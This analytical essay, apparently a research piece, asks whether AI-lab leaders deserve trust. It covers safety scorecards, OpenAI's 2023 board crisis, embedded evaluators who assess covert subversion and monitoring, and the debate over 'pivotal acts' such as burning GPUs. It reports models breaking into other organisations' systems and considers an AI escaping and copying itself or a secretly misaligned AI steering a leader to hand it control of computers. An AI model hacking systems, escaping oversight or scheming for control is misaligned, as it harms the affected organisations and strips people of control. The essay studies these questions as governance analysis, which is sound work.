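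eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any model behaves in use. The institute also campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, so the order of the companies is probably more informative than the harshness of the grades. And the index gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment only weeks before they disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Reviewers who depend on public documents and company surveys can't mark a company down for something the company hasn't noticed.

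Low grades may be more informative than high ones. Suppose that 90% of good leaders and 60% of bad ones would publish a serious safety policy. If an outsider initially thinks a leader is 50% likely to be good, seeing a policy published should raise that estimate only to 60%, but seeing none should lower it to 20%. The scorecards are therefore more useful for identifying developers that nobody should help than for choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither scorecard can reveal much about a leader's aims.

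### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

An organisation's structure can constrain its leader, and OpenAI's founders tried to design one that would. The board of a non-profit controlled the business and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave the public no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

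The evidence about Sam Altman's candour is mixed. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four OpenAI directors who removed Altman as chief executive in 2023, testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and that much of his material came from another executive, Mira Murati. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

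The episode gives clearer evidence about the company's governance. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but couldn't run the company without its staff and its main investor, who wanted him back. The staff may have saved the company from a mistake, but their threat to leave would have worked equally well if every accusation had been true. Many of them also had shares whose value depended on the company surviving. A board like this can constrain a chief executive only if the people it depends on will tolerate its decision.

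In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the corporation's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made several promises, including one that a safety committee under the Foundation could stop the release of a model. State officials can enforce such promises, which makes them more reliable than a statement on a company's website. But the two boards began with mostly the same members, so the Foundation's directors would largely be supervising themselves. Outsiders would have much more reason to trust OpenAI if they saw the committee block a profitable release that management wanted.

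California has since shown that it will act against OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued the company in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and alleged that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". These are one side's allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to produce documents and its executives to testify under oath, which can uncover evidence the company would not have chosen to publish.

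### The White House accord

The promises AI companies made in September 2026 differed in how much they demanded of the companies. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump.

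The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal duties, though it has been called "morally binding". *US AI accord* (Kumari) notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in its auditing provisions. She runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she would profit from stricter rules, but a company that chooses its own auditor and standard can make the audit easy.

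Signing the accord is close to the easy pledge in the table. Anthropic, which has the highest grade in the safety index, and xAI, which has an F, signed it on the same day, so their signatures don't help outsiders judge which company deserves more trust. Their later conduct might help, because the accord gives journalists and legislators a list of things to ask about.

### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

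On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It is giving them access to some internal resources, including models in training, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

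Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to work against its developers:

- training did not reward it;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
- no model has attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

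Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for the reports' conclusions, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access". Thezvi argues that the programme falls short of that promise, though it may satisfy the accord. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies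 it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Some caution is fair, since outsiders inside a leading project could leak its secrets. But the limits restrict access to what staff say when no manager is listening, which would probably be the most informative evidence of the company's character.

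OpenAI's treatment of its own staff adds to this concern. Before announcing the programme, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't yet know who is right. But if former colleagues are now afraid to speak, as Balesni says, outsiders won't learn much unexpected from an approved list of employees.

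The programme fits the third row of the table, a weaker step that leaves the leader in control. It is good news, but it should raise trust in OpenAI by only a few points. It would have counted for more if Altman hadn't first promised something larger, because falling short of a clear promise is a reason to trust him less.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was less convincing. It chose Accenture, a consulting company that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic also pays for Accenture's work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

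Anthropic's October arrangement with METR is much stronger. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can dispute those redactions in public. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared this to the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank can't choose its regulator or decide how much the examiner may see.

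Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators did improve. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of the company's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, although the company removed nothing. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, still need its approval to publish.

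METR has also shown that it will criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. On 5 November, after about 11 weeks with internal data and staff interviews, it published a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

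Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a less definite private version, which METR also read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed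 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and "not yet" two is tiny as a measurement, but it matters more as evidence of candour. Anthropic's safety policy attaches duties to models that greatly accelerate AI research, which gives the company a reason to prefer the lower description. The public version gave readers a tidier account than Anthropic's internal one, and they learned this only because Anthropic had let METR read both and publish its criticism.

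METR's readers can't check most of its reasoning. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but left the main conclusions about risk alone. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and even a company with nothing to hide would have good reason to withhold details that could speed up other developers.

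For now, the public has to rely on METR's judgement. AI companies give METR free use of their models, but it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, which makes it a more credible source than Accenture or Anthropic itself.

It is harder to say how much Anthropic risked by sending this signal. It allowed an unflattering report two weeks before it listed its shares, when a company has strong reason to avoid bad news. But investors may have liked hearing that its models were improving twice as fast. McCandlish also said that the study began well before the September pledge and was separate from it, so it came under broader rules that let Anthropic remove any non-public information. The October terms allow redactions only for categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. A report under those terms that criticised Anthropic's safety practices and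 contained nothing to please investors would be a much better test.

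## When, if ever, should a leader act decisively?

Good evidence that a leader is trustworthy might be enough to justify working for it or slowing down in a race against it. A pivotal act requires much more trust, because a leader that shuts down every rival project also removes most of the people who could stop it if that trust proved mistaken.

### The argument for stopping everyone else

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If the biggest developers all agree to hold back, weaker ones will still get there later, unless hardware and software both stop improving everywhere. Yudkowsky concludes that a leader gains very little by building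 a safe AI and leaving everyone else alone. He thinks it has to use its AI for a pivotal act, something big enough to stop the others, while few of them have AGI.

His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. He thinks no AI weak enough to be harmless could stop the other projects. Using AI to improve public debate, for example, wouldn't stop a careless company six months behind. But an AI that could stop every other project could also kill everyone, so its builders would have to get its design right before they first used it at that level of power.

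In most of the list, Yudkowsky argues that nobody is on course to do this. A leader that cites him as a reason to act would first have to show that it had solved the problem he considers unsolved.

The argument also relies heavily on the leader's character. The leader needs good aims, because anyone who can destroy every rival's computers can probably dictate terms to every government. It needs to be very careful, because it can't rehearse the act at full scale. And it needs sound judgement about whether its own AI is safe, whether its rivals' systems are dangerous, whether persuasion has failed and how much time remains, probably while working in secret. Outside checks can't make up for a failing in any of these, because the act works only if nobody can block it.

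If a leader has an 80% chance of having each of the three qualities, and they are independent, it has only a 51% chance of having them all. To be 75% likely to have all three, it would need about a 91% chance of having each. The qualities may go together in practice, which would improve the odds. But care takes time, and a leader that tests its AI for another six months may no longer be far enough ahead to act.

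### What happens if a leader plans to act

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that an unsafe project would probably follow a safe one if the world let it. But he rejects the conclusion that the first safe project should forcibly shut down the others, whether by hacking, releasing tiny robots that destroy hardware, running media campaigns or making threats.

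Many of Critch's objections concern the years before a pivotal act. A company planning one needs staff who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and that stance makes other institutions unwilling to work with it. As the company grows, its employees know each other less well and start to suspect that colleagues with more ordinary views will betray the plan. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), adds that the chief executive would also have reason to fear the employees, because people willing to attack other companies for the greater good might also steal a copy of the AI and use it against their employer. If the team did build something powerful, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before rivals could defend themselves.

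Rivals would hear about the plan from people who changed jobs. They would fear an attack on their property, and perhaps on themselves, and would take more risks to get ahead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this raises enmity, so the same lead leaves the leader room for fewer precautions. The leader could try to keep its plan secret, but it would then have to deceive its outside evaluators and much of its own staff, which would itself make it less trustworthy.

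Critch also thinks the argument for a pivotal act wrongly assumes that one company has to do everything. On the way to AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and some of those outsiders can help with regulation.

He does want humanity to have a way of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices. People could use them against an AI that had escaped onto the internet, or against a country that was building AGI recklessly. But he objects to AI developers planning to build and use such a capability themselves. It would be dangerous even if a public authority controlled it, and a developer would also be competing with the companies it might attack.

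### Would institutions act in time?

One reader of Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The reader said that people who favour pivotal acts usually imagine a world like the present one, in which they fear extinction and most organisations don't. Telling them it's the UN's job doesn't help if they can't make the UN care. The reader shared Critch's dislike of advocating aggressive unilateral action, but thought these people were much more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions, rather than reasoning badly.

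Later events give each side some support. In 2026, alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos helped bring the United States and China to talks, roughly as Critch had hoped. But nothing agreed in those talks, or in the White House accord with AI companies, could stop a dangerous training run next month.

A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* warned that a "safer" action can mean either one that is less likely to cause harm or one after which harm from any source is less likely. When US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented faulty tests from hurting people, but the lack of testing did much more damage. Similarly, a leader that waits for a committee is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but it may leave everyone exposed to one caused by someone else. The commenter expects careful projects to be much slower than careless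 ones anyway, and so is very reluctant to slow them further.

A safe leader may also have gentler ways to protect people. Another reader of Critch's first essay suggested that such a leader could deploy vaccines against engineered viruses, threaten to shut down only those AIs that tried to harm many people, and help others reach agreements. This approach would require less trust in the leader, because the leader would mostly intervene after others could see a reason to. It would also require defence to be fairly strong, and the reader conceded that less cautious projects might outpace a leader that spent time on safety.

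### Can a leader act without imposing its values?

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares argued in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) that a group forced to carry out a pivotal act should decide as little else as possible. He would prefer competent worldwide cooperation but doesn't expect it, so he thinks the job falls to whoever is in a position to do it. That group should end the immediate danger, then leave the larger questions to a process with room for moral progress. He points out that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had locked in their values, and thinks the same would be true of any society today.

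One commenter objected that no process is neutral, because somebody has to decide whose wishes count and what counts as improving them, and those decisions will reflect that person's own values. A defender of Soares replied that Soares only wants the leader not to favour its current values over other people's, including the values they would hold if their moral understanding improved. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which process to use. People could defend either a vote of all living adults or a century of debate among philosophers as fair, and the two might produce very different worlds.

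Soares is hopeful partly because he thinks people who can align a superintelligence are more likely to be willing to share power. Althaus and colleagues' answer to Yudkowsky applies here too, because a leader could steal the alignment method from someone wiser.

The leader would also have to hand over power when nobody could force it to, and the act might not end quickly. If the leader burned every GPU, factories could make more, so it would have to monitor the factories. An operation meant to last a day could become a permanent police force, and whoever ran that force would have a lot of influence over what followed.

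### A rule that unfit leaders will also follow

Nearly every leader will think that it is fit to act. Advice such as "act decisively if you are ahead and your aims are good" therefore becomes a rule that many unfit leaders will follow as well. Let *G* be the gain when a fit leader acts and *L* the loss when an unfit one does, both compared with not acting. If *f* is the share of fit leaders among those who follow the rule, the average result is

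*f* × *G* − (1 − *f*) × *L*

This is above zero only if *f* is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*). If *G* is 1 and *L* is 3, more than 75% of the leaders who act have to be fit.

Leaders who act decisively may be less fit on average than leaders in general. Suppose that 80 of 100 possible leaders are fit, but half of those 80 doubt themselves enough to hold back, while all 20 unfit leaders go ahead. Then only 40 of the 60 who act, or 67%, are fit. A rule that lets leaders act when they trust themselves can therefore do harm on average even though most leaders are fit.

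Both *G* and *L* depend on what would happen if the leader didn't act. The table uses invented values of 100 for a good future, 0 for extinction, 80 for a fit leader's act and 10 for an unfit leader's act. It assumes that the future will be good if humanity survives without the leader acting.

| Chance of extinction if the leader doesn't act | Value of not acting | Gain if fit (*G*) | Loss if unfit (*L*) | Share of fit leaders needed |
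|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 10 | 60 | 86% |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 40 | 57% |
| 70% | 30 | 50 | 20 | 29% |
| 90% | 10 | 70 | 0 | 0% |

Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain has little reason to ask who the leader is, because even an unfit one could hardly make things worse. Yudkowsky's view is close to this. In the list on MIRI's site, he writes that he would accept an AGI that carried out its pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 30%, that would be a terrible gamble. Two people can therefore agree about how trustworthy AI companies are and still disagree about pivotal acts.

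The leader's aims can matter even when extinction is very likely. Suppose an unfit leader might be a fanatic who would create something worse than extinction, so that an unfit leader's decisive act is worth −50 on average. If the chance of extinction without decisive action is 90%, the share of fit leaders needed to justify acting rises from zero to about 46%.

One commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* named the probability of doom by default as a main source of the disagreement, and put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2–5%. Another, who thought that most of humanity's hope lay in such an act, gave pivotal processes the same 2–5%. The second commenter denied that a pivotal act was a desperate roll of the dice, and compared it to a specific key for a specific lock. But an unfit leader who chooses the wrong act can still do enormous damage, so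 we would still need to know who is carrying it out.

Nobody can measure the chance of doom directly, and the leader would be relying on its own estimate. A leader that wants to act has a motive to believe disaster is close, just as a company that wants to release a model has a motive to believe its rivals are close.

A third commenter thought the leader's initial attitude would hardly matter, because an aligned AGI would talk the leader out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. This might work if the leader were honestly mistaken about whether the act would succeed. But an AI that is merely intent-aligned would advise the leader on how to get what the leader wants, and the leader could ignore that advice. A secretly misaligned AI would have its own reasons to recommend an act that gave it control of the world's computers.

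### When several actors could each act alone

Mistakes become more likely when several actors are each able to carry out the act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group of altruists who each follow their own judgement will act too often. If each of *N* actors independently has a chance *p* of wrongly deciding that a harmful act is good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

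1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five actors each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 41%. None of them has to be selfish or unusually careless, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), gives each actor an estimate of the act's value that contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single actor has about a 16% chance of thinking the act is worthwhile, but the chance that at least one of four will think so is about 50%. In this model, each actor can correct for the problem by asking what it should believe if its estimate is the highest in the group. If good and bad acts are equally likely beforehand, a single actor should go ahead when its estimate is above zero, but each of four actors should go ahead only when its estimate is above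 1.

The chance of a wrongful act would be lower than 41% if the actors tended to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they had read the same research. But Yudkowsky's forecast implies that the number of actors will grow. If the first leader wisely holds back, five others may face the same choice within two years, and each can tell itself that it has to act before somebody worse does.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. It lists people who did a lot of good by acting alone, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Commenters answered that new technology can have global and irreversible effects. Tubman and Petrov also had very little power compared with the institutions they defied,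 whereas a leader with a decisive strategic advantage would be overruling everyone else, with nobody able to stop it.

### Spreading the work across many actors

A pivotal process gives other people chances to object before one leader's mistake affects everyone. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse devices shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. If several states and companies each built parts of it, the change would be gradual and cause less alarm than if one institution imposed the whole system.

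Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how scary such plans are, and that a vague plan can easily sound less frightening than it is. Another commenter wondered how the system would tell a rogue AI from a human hacker, and whether it would fire on a target in China. Critch had said that his example needed many more details, but these are still good questions, because a system that many institutions run together can also be oppressive.

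The numbers in the table can show what a process gains and loses. Suppose the chance of extinction is 70%, and a process has an even chance of reducing it to 30%. Trying the process is then worth 50 points, compared with 30 for doing nothing. Choosing the process over a pivotal act gains 40 points if the leader is unfit and loses 30 if the leader is fit. When the alternative to a pivotal act is this process rather than doing nothing, the share of fit leaders needed to justify the act rises from 29% to 57%.

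If time is so short that the process has only a 10% chance of working, it is worth 34 points. That is 24 points better than a pivotal act when the leader is unfit and 46 points worse when the leader is fit, so the share of leaders who must be fit to justify a pivotal act falls to 34%. The case for a pivotal act therefore gets stronger the longer everyone puts off building an alternative, which gives people who distrust the likely leaders the most reason to start early.

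Collective decision processes can also go wrong. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also arises when any one party can spoil a joint project, such as a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. If five countries must all take part and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the project fails 41% of the time.

One of their remedies is to give the decision to the group as a whole. Suppose five governments share Critch's emergency shutdown capability and any three can use it. If each independently has a 10% chance of judging wrongly, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is less than 1%, and so is the chance of failing to act when they should. Governments that share intelligence or fear the same rival would make some of the same mistakes, so the real figures would be higher. Even so, requiring a majority is far better than letting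 any one government order a shutdown or letting any one block it.

Some emergencies would move too fast for a vote. If a leader's own AI escaped and began copying itself, the leader should cut it off immediately and explain afterwards. Other actors could agree in advance on what the leader may do in such a case, including which outside systems it may disable. Everyone would see the reason to act, and the action could be narrow. The case for acting alone against rivals who haven't yet built anything dangerous is much weaker, because the leader has to be right about its own character, its AI and the future, and outsiders can't check any of these in time.

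Like the safeguards against coups, a shared arrangement has to be in place early, because a leader that can already ignore the other four governments doesn't need their votes.

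## Whose lead, if anyone's, should be widened?

A government that wants to widen a careful developer's lead has to guess who will be ahead when its policy takes effect. New chip controls and power stations can take years to make a difference, and another company may be ahead by then.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into one index of what language models can do. GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 more models reached the top and stayed there for a median of about seven weeks.

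The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but Epoch AI counted models rather than companies, and OpenAI often overtook its own previous model. The scores and release dates imply that OpenAI had the top model between September 2024 and June 2026, except for about six weeks when Google DeepMind led.

That makes the leading company look fairly easy to predict, but the index is a poor guide to who controls the most capable systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so the gap is roughly a week of progress. On the index, a lead also starts only when a model is released, although the developer may have been using it internally for months. A single score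 can't show how many chips a company has, or how good its models are at the hacking and AI research that would matter most to someone seeking power.

The gap between countries has been steadier than the gap between companies. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Policymakers can therefore be more confident about which country a measure will help than about which company.

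### Helping every company in a country

American limits on chip exports to China help all American developers, including Anthropic, which got a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, and xAI, which got an F. But they don't widen the gaps between those developers. Suppose the limits increase the lead over China from seven months to twelve, while the two best American companies stay one month apart. If the leading company stops for three months to test a model, the other still catches up after one. The five extra months make AI safer only if something, such as a law or an agreement, makes both companies use them for safety work.

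A government could instead tie its help to conduct. It might offer faster permits for data centres, or time on public supercomputers, only to developers that host independent evaluators and devote a fixed share of their computing power to safety. The government wouldn't have to predict which company will lead, because any company could qualify, and it could withdraw the help if a company's conduct got worse.

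Somebody would have to judge that conduct, though, and companies would learn to pass the test. The US Department of War punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so an administration that could pick the leader might reward obedience instead of good conduct. Writing the conditions into law and letting courts review each decision would make this harder.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

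Developers can offer conditional support too. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

It is unclear whether this promise still stands. In April, Altman set out new principles for OpenAI without mentioning it (*Our principles*, 2026). He wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside (*OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, 2026). But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, and Altman hadn't withdrawn it. He promised to be transparent about when, how and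 why the company's principles change, so OpenAI should be able to answer plainly.

The Charter doesn't name anyone to decide which projects qualify. OpenAI's own leaders would have to conclude that a competitor was closer to AGI and deserved their help, at great cost to their business. They could put this off indefinitely by finding fault with the competitor's values or doubting its chances.

If the promise worked, the benefit could be large. If America's top developers all stopped competing and backed one project, its lead would grow from a few weeks to about seven months, the average gap to the best Chinese models. But they might choose the wrong project, or a good one might change once it had their chips and researchers. Altman seems to recognise the danger. Desmarais quotes him as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the solution is to share the technology so that nobody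 has the ring.

Stopping competition gives the leader time, while assistance also gives it power. If the leader wastes the time or throws out its evaluators, a rival that paused can start again only if it kept its chips and staff. A safer version of the clause would therefore start with a pause, on conditions agreed in advance, and let an outside body judge whether the leader was meeting them.

### One project or several?

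A government could end the race between its own companies by merging them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, examines how this would affect racing, security and power.

A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but the benefit might be small, since regulation could also restrain them and competition sometimes leads companies to publish safety research or expose one another's faults. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a US government that had created the project to beat China would find a pause harder to defend politically.

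The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it would also attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones. A very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones.

The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also be closer to the government, partly because there is only one president to deal with. Forethought thinks a merger is probably bad on balance for this reason, but is very unsure. It also warns against being confident that centralising would be good.

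That verdict depends partly on how likely AI takeover is, which Forethought puts below 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that a merger would cut the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but raise the risk of human takeover from 5% to 10%. The combined risk would rise from 15% to 18% if the risk of AI takeover started at 10%, but fall from 55% to 50% if it started at 50%. If both kinds of takeover are equally bad, the merger is worthwhile only when the risk of AI takeover starts above 25%.

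The design of a project may matter more than the number of projects. A single project could train and test the basic models, then share slightly weaker ones with companies that would compete to sell them. If there are several projects, a central body could decide when any of them may train a much more capable system. A government can also limit the leader's advantage without merging projects. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rival developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best, after adjusting for better algorithms.

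Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* makes a case for a single project with a monopoly on AGI, run by several countries. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation through which many governments shared communications satellites. The monopoly would end the race, and the partners would have to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. This arrangement is a better answer to doubt about the leader than a purely American project, provided the partners can still enforce their rights after the project succeeds.

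### Letting more people own the leader

Governments could let much of the world buy a share of whoever is ahead, rather than choosing a leader or merging companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation while people, pension funds and governments around the world invest in them. He wants even rival countries to buy in, perhaps up to 20% each. He calls the model close to the status quo and doesn't claim great confidence in it.

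Bostrom hopes that powerful investors would defend the company's independence because their money depended on it. He also hopes that rival states with a stake would have less reason to race or be hostile. If Chinese investors owned a fifth of an American AGI company, for example, Beijing would lose money by attacking its data centres. That loss might not be enough to deter an attack if Beijing expected the company's success to leave it powerless.

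He also argues that the plan would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude almost 96% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90–0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and only them. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the first figure measures wealth more than control.

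Control could be much narrower than ownership, so many people could receive dividends from a leader whom none of them could remove. In one of Bostrom's examples, some shares carry one vote each and others carry 1,000, and the 1,000-vote shares might go to founders. If founders held 1% of all shares as the 1,000-vote kind and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would control 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too.

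Under the proposal, the host country could still regulate the company or stop it from training a dangerous model, but would promise not to nationalise it. Some of the company's data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its word. This protects a decent company from a bad president, but the protection would also apply if the company were bad and the president decent. Shareholders' rights depend on courts, which a company with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to ignore.

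### Spreading access and strengthening defence

Wider access to AI would weaken the leader's hold more directly than wider ownership. Some of this happens anyway. According to Epoch AI, the best downloadable models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The Centre for Future Generations argues that such models help prevent a concentration of power but require strong defences against misuse. A four-month lag may also be too long if takeoff is fast.

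Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to build those defences first. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argued for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a powerful protector, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. If this worked, a leader's intentions would matter less, because other people could withstand an attack. It would fail if AI made attack much easier than defence, and some of these technologies, such as air filters, wouldn't stop an AI takeover.

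Buterin also ran nine polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by one group, which could be a company, a government or an international body. In every poll, most respondents chose delay. But they were mostly his social media followers who chose to answer, and cryptocurrency attracts people who distrust central authority. The polls also didn't include the option of a race between several companies, which is much closer to what is happening. They suggest that some technology enthusiasts would accept a long delay to avoid a monopoly, but they can't show what the public wants.

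In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin described an emergency brake that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. Each approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use the brake to help a favoured actor get ahead. However, any one of the three bodies could shut down all the chips by refusing approval. If each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance of a needless shutdown would be 27%.

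### Slowing everyone down

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years after it would otherwise arrive in the scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

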